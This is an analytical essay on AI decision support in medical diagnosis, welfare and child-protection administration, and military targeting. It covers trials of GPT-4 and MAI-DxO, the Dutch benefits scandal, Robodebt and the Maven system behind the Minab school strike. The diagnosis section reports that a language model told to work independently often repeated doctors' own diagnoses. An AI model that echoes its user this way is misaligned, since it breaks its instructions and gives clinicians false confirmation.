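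Neither study shows that the software prevents cancer. Many adenomas never become dangerous, and the American device did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. A large European trial now under way should show whether detection software reduces bowel cancer and deaths from it.

The American doctors' impressions did not reliably reflect the device's effect. In a survey of those who had it, 40% thought it had made no difference to their detection rate, and half said it gave too many false alarms. An editorial published with the study warned that the device could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it, a concern related to the wider evidence on deskilling.

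### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

In colonoscopy, the doctor and the software work at the same time, but a hospital using a language model can choose which of them analyses a case first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders in *From tool to teammate*. Seventy American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both.

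The researchers randomly assigned 27 doctors to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered without AI, using ordinary references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers. Physicians who did not know where each answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
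|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary references | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

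Some of the improvement among doctors who answered first may have come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the AI's advice. The 75% is the score of these doctors' own initial answers, before they had the advice and looked again, and no group took a second look without AI. The advice also made some answers worse. After it, these doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

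The order of answering affected the AI's answers as well as the doctors'. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently of the doctor's answers, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list 48% of the time when the doctor had answered first, and 3% of the time when the AI had answered first. A doctor who suspects coeliac disease and then finds it on the AI's list may think she has independent support, when the model has only repeated her suspicion. After the trial, 97% of the doctors who answered first said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list. Hospitals can avoid the problem by sending the model the case without the doctor's answer.

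Showing doctors the AI's answer first avoids that problem but creates the opposite risk, that they adopt the AI's answer. Doing so would usually have helped in Everett's trial, because the AI scored higher than the doctors did. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about the effect of a wrong first opinion. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer first made physicians defer to it more but did not make them more accurate.

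A doctor can catch some errors in an AI's first opinion by checking it against the facts. One participant noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the 100.4°F threshold for a fever. It is harder to notice that the AI's list of possible diagnoses omits a disease the doctor hasn't thought of either.

Doctors may also use these systems less thoroughly than a structured trial requires. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. Left to themselves, they mostly used a language model to look up facts or confirm what they already thought, often skimming its answer for one supporting detail. They engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. A study of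 12 people cannot establish how common this habit is, but it suggests that a "second opinion" from a model may amount to very little in practice.

### Diagnosis from the first question

Everett's doctors received the history, examination and test results together, but a family doctor seeing a tired patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built its MAI-DxO system to work in this stepwise way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) explains the original version. Each simulated case in the paper opens with two or three sentences about a patient. A doctor or an AI then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases only what the doctor or AI requests.

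In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays all five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading one, and another objects to expensive tests that add little. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

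Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

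*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) had earlier criticised the original study for denying physicians textbooks and the help of colleagues. The open-book comparison partly answers this criticism, since textbooks and online references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left a gap of 47. The criticism about colleagues still applies because the physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice they would refer many of the hardest cases to specialists.

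Simulated cases also leave out much of what makes diagnosis difficult. The model that holds the file answers in clear clinical language, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom, play it down or misunderstand the question. If a participant orders a test that the original doctors never did, the model invents a plausible result. The simulation charges for tests but ignores the pain, risk and waiting they involve. It also ends with the diagnosis, so doctors never get the chance to reconsider after a treatment fails.

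The journal cases included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The rate of such false alarms matters a great deal for a complaint as common as tiredness. Suppose one tired patient in 1,000 has a particular rare disease, and a system recognises it but also wrongly suspects it in 2% of the others. There would then be about 20 false alarms for every real case. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and doctors will independently assess the same patients.

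Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) reports that it matched and often outperformed doctors. In one case it correctly identified a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as the likely explanation for the illness. Real records are a harder test than edited case reports, but they contain only what someone chose to ask and write down. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, recommends using such models only to supplement a doctor's judgment until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive.

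A model that scores well on final diagnoses may also be weak at earlier steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found language models accurate on final diagnoses but poorer at listing the possibilities. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order. A model that leaves bowel cancer off the list when a woman first complains of tiredness is of little use to her, even if it can name the cancer once it has her colonoscopy report.

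### Closing normal cases without a doctor

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not show what would happen if software cleared some scans alone. The German screening study gives a rough idea, because radiologists there also read the scans the software tagged as normal. They found 20 cancers among them, or about 0.13 per 1,000, compared with about six per 1,000 among women whose scans were read without the software. There were about 400 further reviews of the scans tagged as normal for each cancer found.

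If the software had closed these cases, the radiologists would have had about 59% fewer AI-supported examinations to read, and 20 women would have been diagnosed later. A programme that finds about 70% of cancers, as German screening did from 2011 to 2016, would miss several hundred in a group of this size. The radiologists could also have spent the time they saved on the more suspicious scans. But 20 is a minimum, because it excludes cancers that the radiologists also missed, and they may have looked less carefully at scans tagged as normal.

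A hospital that closed normal cases in this way would find it hard to tell if the software got worse. If radiologists had read a random 5% of the closed scans in the German study, they would have read about 7,700 scans and could have found roughly one cancer, which is far too few to reveal even a doubling of missed cancers. The hospital would have to wait for interval cancers to appear, which can take two years, and the software might have changed several times by then.

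### Whether the doctor should have the final word

One response to all these risks is to insist that a doctor always has the final word. This is easy to defend only while the doctor is the better diagnostician. If the machine is right more often, a doctor who rejects its diagnosis without some special reason is more likely than not to be making a mistake.

Patients reveal things to doctors that never reach the record. A tired woman might mention on her way out that she takes painkillers every day for her knee, and some painkillers can cause stomach bleeding. She might also look much sicker than her results suggest. An AI system that has only her file cannot take either fact into account.

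Another reason is that patients value different things. A healthy 58-year-old may want every test that could find a cancer, while a frail 90-year-old with the same blood results may prefer to avoid a colonoscopy. We can't judge either choice by how accurately a system diagnoses disease. As in Durán and Jongsma's example of the premature babies, two people can accept the same estimate and reasonably act differently.

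Defenders of the doctor's final word also point to unusual presentations, where a patient does not resemble the cases a system learned from. Everett and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which AI did well at large-scale image analysis but people remained better at ambiguous cases. The MAI-DxO results weaken this argument for rare diseases, since the system led physicians by 47 points on the very hard cases and 33 on the typical ones. However, every published case has a known answer and a file with enough evidence to reach it, so these results do not show how the system would handle a new disease or a mislabelled blood sample. A doctor who has met the patient may be the first to suspect that something in the file is wrong.

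The case against giving doctors the final word is that they have rarely used it well. In Everett's trial, neither group of assisted doctors scored higher than the AI alone. Rahdari and colleagues cite a trial of treatment and management decisions by 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 alone did about as well as physicians who used it. In four of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors' overrides made the results worse than the AI's own.

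The gap in the Microsoft study would make the task harder still. By the override formula, if errors are independent, a physician who is right 36% of the time and works with a machine that is right 83% of the time would have to override its wrong answers at nearly nine times the rate at which she overrides its correct ones. For the emergency cases, the ratio would be about 4.5. Of the seven clinical studies, only the small one on spinal X-rays had a ratio above 3.

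Patients' values are a reason to give the patient, with the doctor's help, the final word on treatment, but not a reason to let the doctor decide which disease the patient has. Unrecorded facts do bear on the diagnosis, but the doctor can often add them to the file and run the system again. If she still disagrees with the result, the hospital could ask her to write down the information she has that the system lacks, so that a colleague can check it. This rule would sometimes stop her from acting on a sound hunch that she could not put into words.

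A hospital could also set rules for overrides according to their risks. A doctor who wants another test despite a reassuring result could simply order it, since the main drawbacks are expense, delay and the risks of the test. A doctor who wants to dismiss a warning could need the agreement of a colleague who has not seen the software's answer. A similar arrangement did better than ordinary advice-taking in the simulations by Berger and colleagues.

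The claim that a doctor should always have the final word is therefore too strong. It is weakest for tasks such as reading a mammogram, where the radiologist and the software examine the same image and the hospital can count the errors of both. If the software proved more accurate on the hospital's own patients, letting one radiologist dismiss its warnings could lead to deaths. The claim is much stronger for the woman who complains of tiredness, because her doctor can see and question her, and the evidence that a machine would do better comes from simulations and written records. Whether a doctor who deferred to the machine would be liable for malpractice if it was wrong is a separate question.

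## Government decisions about individuals

Suppose a cleaner claims a benefit that covers part of her childcare costs. She states her income, working hours and the name of the nursery, and the agency compares her answers with tax and population records. It selects some claims for scrutiny and pays the others. For each selected claim, an official asks for contracts and bank statements and works out what the rules allow. The agency then sends a letter that grants, reduces or refuses the benefit. If the cleaner disagrees, she can ask the agency to reconsider and then appeal to a court.

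Software can take over much of this work. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes how the Netherlands handles child benefit, a general payment to parents. When a municipality registers a birth, a computer prepares the claim and the parents only have to check it. In 2014 a computer decided 77% of the claims. Officials decided the rest, because the system had tagged a claim as a possible fraud risk or because the case involved another country and the records were incomplete. The decision then goes to a second agency, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement. An error at the start can therefore affect a payment from an agency that the parents have never contacted.

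Software that calculates a benefit determines the outcome, whereas software that scores claims for fraud only recommends whom to investigate, and an official still decides. In practice, a fraud score can also decide a case, although fraud scoring looks safer because the software does not itself refuse claims.

### How selection can decide a case

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims from each of two districts, and 10% of the claims in each contain an innocent mistake. A family loses its benefit if an official finds the mistake. The software sends officials 2% of the first district's claims and 10% of the second's, so they find about 20 mistakes in the first district and 100 in the second. Five times as many families lose their benefit in the second district, although mistakes are equally common in both.

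An appeal is unlikely to expose this, because a judge who looks at one file will find a real mistake and a refusal that follows the rules. The decision letter may mention a missing invoice without explaining why an official opened the file. If the agency then trains new software on its records and treats unchecked claims as correct, the second district will look five times as risky, which is a form of the selective labels problem.

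Selection for investigation can also harm people whose claims are correct. If the agency stops the cleaner's payments while it investigates, she may be unable to pay the nursery. She could lose the childcare place and then her job before an official clears her.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Before computers, the official who handled a case had a great deal of power over its outcome. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this worked with Dutch student grants. Officials knew many of the students and estimated the incomes of parents who kept poor accounts. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

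Bovens and Zouridis call officials like these street-level bureaucrats, meaning public employees who deal directly with citizens and have room for judgment. From the mid-1960s, computers began to store the students' details and print the decisions. Fixed forms and built-in decision trees later narrowed officials' choices and turned them into "screen-level" bureaucrats. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides the routine cases, and the people who turn the law into software make the important choices. For example, officials used to judge for each student whether the parents were unwilling to pay towards their child's studies, but now a designer sets one definition of unwillingness for all students.

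This removes some arbitrary treatment, since the software will not cut a girl's grant because she can sew unless someone programs it to. But the older safeguards, such as a superior's signature, an internal legal check and an appeal to a court, are mostly checks on individual decisions, so they are poorly suited to reviewing a designer's choice that applies to two million people.

Bovens and Zouridis were writing about programmed rules, which a designer can state. The designer of a learned model instead chooses the past cases to train it on, the outcome to predict and the score at which the system flags a file. Training then sets how much each fact counts, so a fact may count against a claimant without anyone having decided that it should.

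Caseworkers still have some influence. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that computers had hidden officials' discretion rather than moved it elsewhere. When a person's complicated circumstances have to be entered on a fixed form, the official can still choose which box to tick.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax administration pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later. After a fraud scandal in 2013, politicians demanded stricter checks, and the administration introduced a risk classification model. The model had learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores.

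The model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about the reasons for the scores. They could not tell whether a score reflected an implausible number of childcare hours or the applicant's nationality, so they could only search the whole file for something wrong.

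Officials often found something wrong, because the rules were complicated and parents had to document every cost. If a mother had received €12,000 for a year and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own contribution, the administration held that she had no right to any benefit for that year and demanded the full €12,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also recorded many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and the administration then refused them an affordable repayment plan. A parent with a high score could therefore end up in debt and be treated as a fraudster because of a missing receipt.

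Parents lost savings, homes and jobs. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all failed them, and the government resigned the next month. Almost 70,000 parents had applied for compensation by the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Statistics Netherlands counted over 1,600 cases in which the authorities had placed a child of affected parents outside the home between 2015 and 2021. It found no evidence that the affair had made placements more likely when it compared these families with similar ones.

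The model did not cause all of this harm. A separate anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of their customers. In 2014 it stopped payments to more than 200 families who used a single agency, before anyone had assessed their claims individually. The compensation figures do not show how many victims the model had selected. A wrongful selection would also have done far less damage if the law had let the administration recover only the €300 in doubt.

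The opacity of the scores mattered most because it made the discrimination harder to challenge. An official, parent or judge who had seen "not Dutch" among the reasons for a score could have objected. Telling officials the reasons would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which everyone involved could already read.

### Robodebt, a simple rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a larger scale without using a learned model. From 2015 the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared this fortnightly average with what the person had reported each fortnight. Entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight, so the average was wrong for anyone whose earnings varied.

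Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the software would assume that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, her false debt is

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850.

Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, often by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government asked recipients to disprove the figure, sometimes years later, and demanded repayment if they could not. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

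Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled repeatedly that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the issue before a higher court, but the government continued the scheme without appealing. It did not concede the point in the Federal Court until November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it.

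Robodebt's method was simple enough for lawyers to find the error before the scheme began. The scheme failed because officials and ministers went ahead without legal authority, shifted the burden of proof to recipients and ignored rulings against them. An interpretable model would not have prevented this, although the method's simplicity did make the illegality easier to prove.

### What limits a caseworker's oversight

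Staff in Poland's job centres could overrule their software, a power that Robodebt had largely removed, but they seldom did. From 2014 the software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help each person could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the score used 24 pieces of information. Some came from an interview in which staff had to match each answer to a fixed list, such as 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. About 30% of people fell into the third group, for whom job centres could offer little.

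Staff could change the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The software required a written justification only when staff changed the result. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, unemployed people could not appeal against the result.

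It was unclear what counted as the right group for a person, and so whether the low override rate was harmless. The law called for help that suited each person's needs, but internal documents show that the ministry tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in the first group, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. It later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, and expected this to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. A person could therefore move to another group although nothing in her life had changed. The ministry, rather than programmers, made the decisive choice in this case, which qualifies Bovens and Zouridis's account of who gains power.

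Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, uses the Polish system to argue that research on oversight has focused too much on people's cognitive limits. She identifies four other influences on what frontline staff can do: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself. Training on automation bias would not have given Polish clerks more time for each interview or made it safer for them to contradict the software. AlgorithmWatch found that practice also varied between job centres. In many, the computer's result was final, while in others staff treated it as one part of a broader assessment. Poland scrapped the system in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which data the system could use.

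### Risk scores in child protection

The best field evidence in favour of such advice comes from a county in Colorado. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect there, a team of about six social workers uses the caller's account and the family's records to decide whether to send an investigator. The team investigates about 30% of reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. They randomly assigned households so that teams could see the scores for some children but not others. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

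In hospital records, children averaged 0.21 later injury visits without the score and 0.06 fewer with it, a reduction of 29%. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, calculated from the published standard error, is about 6% to 51%. This result comes from the 3,431 children who entered in the first year. Grimon and Mills had not planned to use that subsample, but chose it to allow time for injuries to appear. They report that their main hospital findings also hold in the full sample.

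The teams did not achieve this by following the score, since they investigated no more families than before and no more of the children with high scores. With the score available, investigators more often found existing injuries among the children they visited, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to less harm later. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score freed teams to concentrate on the current allegation by summarising the family's history. Discussion notes partly support this, since teams with the score more often mentioned siblings, custody, and what was new or urgent. The benefit was largest in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

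The score also seemed to reduce unequal treatment. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. The whole trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

This tool was much less opaque than a neural network. It was a form of regression, which adds up weighted facts. The workers had helped to design it and knew what kinds of information it used. They knew that it did not use the current allegation, so they could tell what they needed to add.

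*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings held by similar teams in another Colorado county, Douglas County, soon after it introduced a comparable score. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only some of the teams had access to the score. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range, such as a 12, which one worker called "a very neutral number for me".

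When a score conflicted with the workers' judgement, they looked for a fault in the tool, saying that it gave too much weight to old events or to alcohol, or that it lacked context. One team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 after a worker argued that the score did not reflect the nuances of the parenting. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In one, a score of 16 led a worker to take unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to pass on new concerns about sexual abuse to colleagues already handling the child's case.

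Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with the odds of investigation being anywhere from about 60% lower to 80% higher when a score is ten points higher.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. In the trial too, high scores did not lead to more investigations, and the gains came from how teams used other information. Counting the decisions that the score changed could miss such an effect. Teams in the trial saw the score before they deliberated, whereas teams in Douglas County were told to reach an initial view first. This may matter, because doctors who have already committed to an answer tend to keep it. But the timing was only one of several differences between the counties, and the transcripts do not show whether children in Douglas County were safer.

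Making such tools useful takes work that a trial's main result does not show. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied another American agency for two years. Caseworkers there had to collect information for the algorithms and repair the disruption the algorithms caused, with little time for either. One simple tool led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

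### Whether to rely on human oversight

Many governments allow algorithms in important decisions only if a person oversees their use. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stressed the official's freedom to disagree with the algorithm, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result. Green argues that the stricter policies also fail, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and explanations do not reliably help them.

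He also thinks these policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed tool seem acceptable. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score, when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose unless it can change sentences, and that if it does change them, it needs to be good enough for the task.

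Human oversight can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. After a faulty facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the software companies blamed the investigators. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the investigators because they had chosen to use an unreliable system.

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before any official has to supervise it. An agency would first publish a report showing that the use should not be banned outright, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. If officials are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also have to present experiments showing that they can do so and that decisions improve. The public or an elected body would then have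 to approve the report. Green bases the proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Such a review might have stopped the Dutch model, because the agency would have had to defend its use of nationality in public. It might also have stopped Robodebt. The Australian government ignored its lawyers' advice in private, which would have been harder after publishing the formula and inviting objections.

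The Colorado trial is evidence against the general claim that people and algorithms work badly together in government. It also gives some support to letting teams override the score. When teams had the score and still declined to investigate high-scoring children, those children came to little more harm than average. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this would have done no better than the teams with the score, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the teams did better.

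But the trial tested the effect of giving an algorithm to people who already make the decisions, whereas Green's main concern is whether people can make a flawed algorithm safe. No group in the trial received a faulty score, and the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. The result therefore does not show that the Colorado teams would have caught a model that penalised foreign parents.

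The trial fits Green's proposal quite well, since he accepts algorithms in decisions that need judgment if rigorous research shows a benefit. But his order of events is difficult to follow here. He wants laboratory experiments before an agency adopts a tool, and these could test whether social workers notice planted errors in the scores, but not whether children suffer fewer injuries over the following year. To learn whether the tool protects children, a reviewing body would have to approve a limited randomised trial before deciding on wider use.

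## Military command and targeting

A military strike usually involves eight steps. Suppose an air force is looking for hidden missiles. During collection, satellites, drones and radio receivers gather data about an area. During detection, an analyst notices trucks arriving at a warehouse every night. During target development, other analysts work out what the warehouse is for, who uses it and exactly where it is. Planners then choose a weapon and an aircraft. Lawyers and civilian-harm specialists consider whether the strike would be lawful and how to protect people nearby. A commander approves or refuses the strike, a crew carries it out, and analysts study new images to assess the damage.

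The time available to check a target depends on what the target is. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list, compiled over decades, of sites that analysts select in advance. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers normally look at each site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers don't have time to do this for a missile launcher that stops beside a road for ten minutes.

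People at each step rely largely on the work done before. If analysts have labelled a school as a barracks, planners will choose a weapon suited to a barracks, and a lawyer told that only soldiers use the building may correctly advise that the law permits an attack on such a place. The missile will then hit a school even if everyone after the analysts did competent work.

### What the Maven Smart System does

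The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the software company Palantir built. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes several functions that news reports often lump together as "AI".

Maven's image recognition uses neural networks to search satellite images and live drone video for objects such as vehicles, and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can look at the same picture and accept or reject the label, much as a radiologist can check a marked region of a mammogram. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30%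 in bad weather and other difficult conditions. If each label were a yes-or-no question and Maven were right 60% of the time, an analyst who was right 84% of the time would gain from using it only if she accepted its correct labels at more than 3.5 times the rate at which she accepted its wrong ones.

CSIS reports that the system has since improved greatly. Even the older version could be useful, because often nobody was watching the video. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

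Data fusion puts information from many sources on one map. Central Command's version of Maven used 179 sources in 2024. Analysts previously consulted separate systems, sometimes collecting printouts from terminals in different places. The map saves them that work, but it may show a symbol based on that morning's drone video next to one based on a record that nobody has checked for ten years.

A ranking algorithm proposes which aircraft or unit should carry out a strike, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target. Planners can check much of this with arithmetic. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has said Maven also generates plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

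Language models answer questions that staff ask in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon decided in 2026 to remove from its systems, did this work in the Iran war. Accounts differ on whether it also proposed targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Both accounts could describe the same output if staff treat the points of interest as suggested targets.

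| Step | What people decide | What Maven contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Where to send drones and satellites | Combines the incoming data on one map |
| Detection | Whether a marked object is what the label says | Marks possible targets in images and video |
| Target development | What a site is for, and whether its record is current | Fused data, document summaries and suggested points of interest |
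| Choice of weapon | Which unit strikes, and with what | Ranks the available options |
| Legal and civilian-harm review | Whether the strike is lawful, and how to limit harm | Displays recorded information about civilians in the area |
| Approval | Whether to strike | Presents the target and the options together |
| Strike | Whether to call it off | Passes on the order |
| Damage assessment | What the strike hit | Shows new images of the site |

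CSIS does not describe any function for judging whether a strike is lawful. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target (Defense One, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people will always make the final decision. The dispute is about how much those people can examine before deciding.

### How long reviewers have for each target

Writers on Maven's speed often cite two figures. In an exercise by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS dates this result to exercises in 2023 and 2024, while *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates it to 2022. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war of 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times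 what was possible before.

Combining the two figures gives an idea of the pace. If 20 people each work one 12-hour shift in a day, they have

20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 person-minutes,

or 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, if they do nothing else. On the same shifts, a cell of 2,000 would have 1,440 minutes for each target, or 24 hours of one person's work.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Iran. The 20 people belonged to an army corps on exercise, whereas a regional command at war, with a much larger staff, produced the 1,000 targets. Analysts had also put fixed sites such as military bases on target lists years earlier. Even so, the targeting work for Iran was hurried. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found Maven helped staff build and vet proposed target lists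 in minutes instead of hours.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The evidence suggests they were American Tomahawks fired during an attack on a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

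The school had once been part of the base. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. American databases still listed the site as a military facility.

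An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

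The software that staff used to develop targets also contained warnings to recheck old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials repeatedly ignored these warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Vetting is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it before the attack.

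No civilian-harm official reviewed the site either, according to the Bloomberg investigation. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack and analysing the risks to them in depth. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one by the time of the war.

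Counts of the dead vary. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, had identified at least 157 victims by name by 8 October, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, but in April the local prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156. A March story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180. The figures of 156 and 157 are probably the most reliable, because investigators compiled them from individual names.

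The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late October. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted an initial report in April. Central Command has held the report since then. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end". Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

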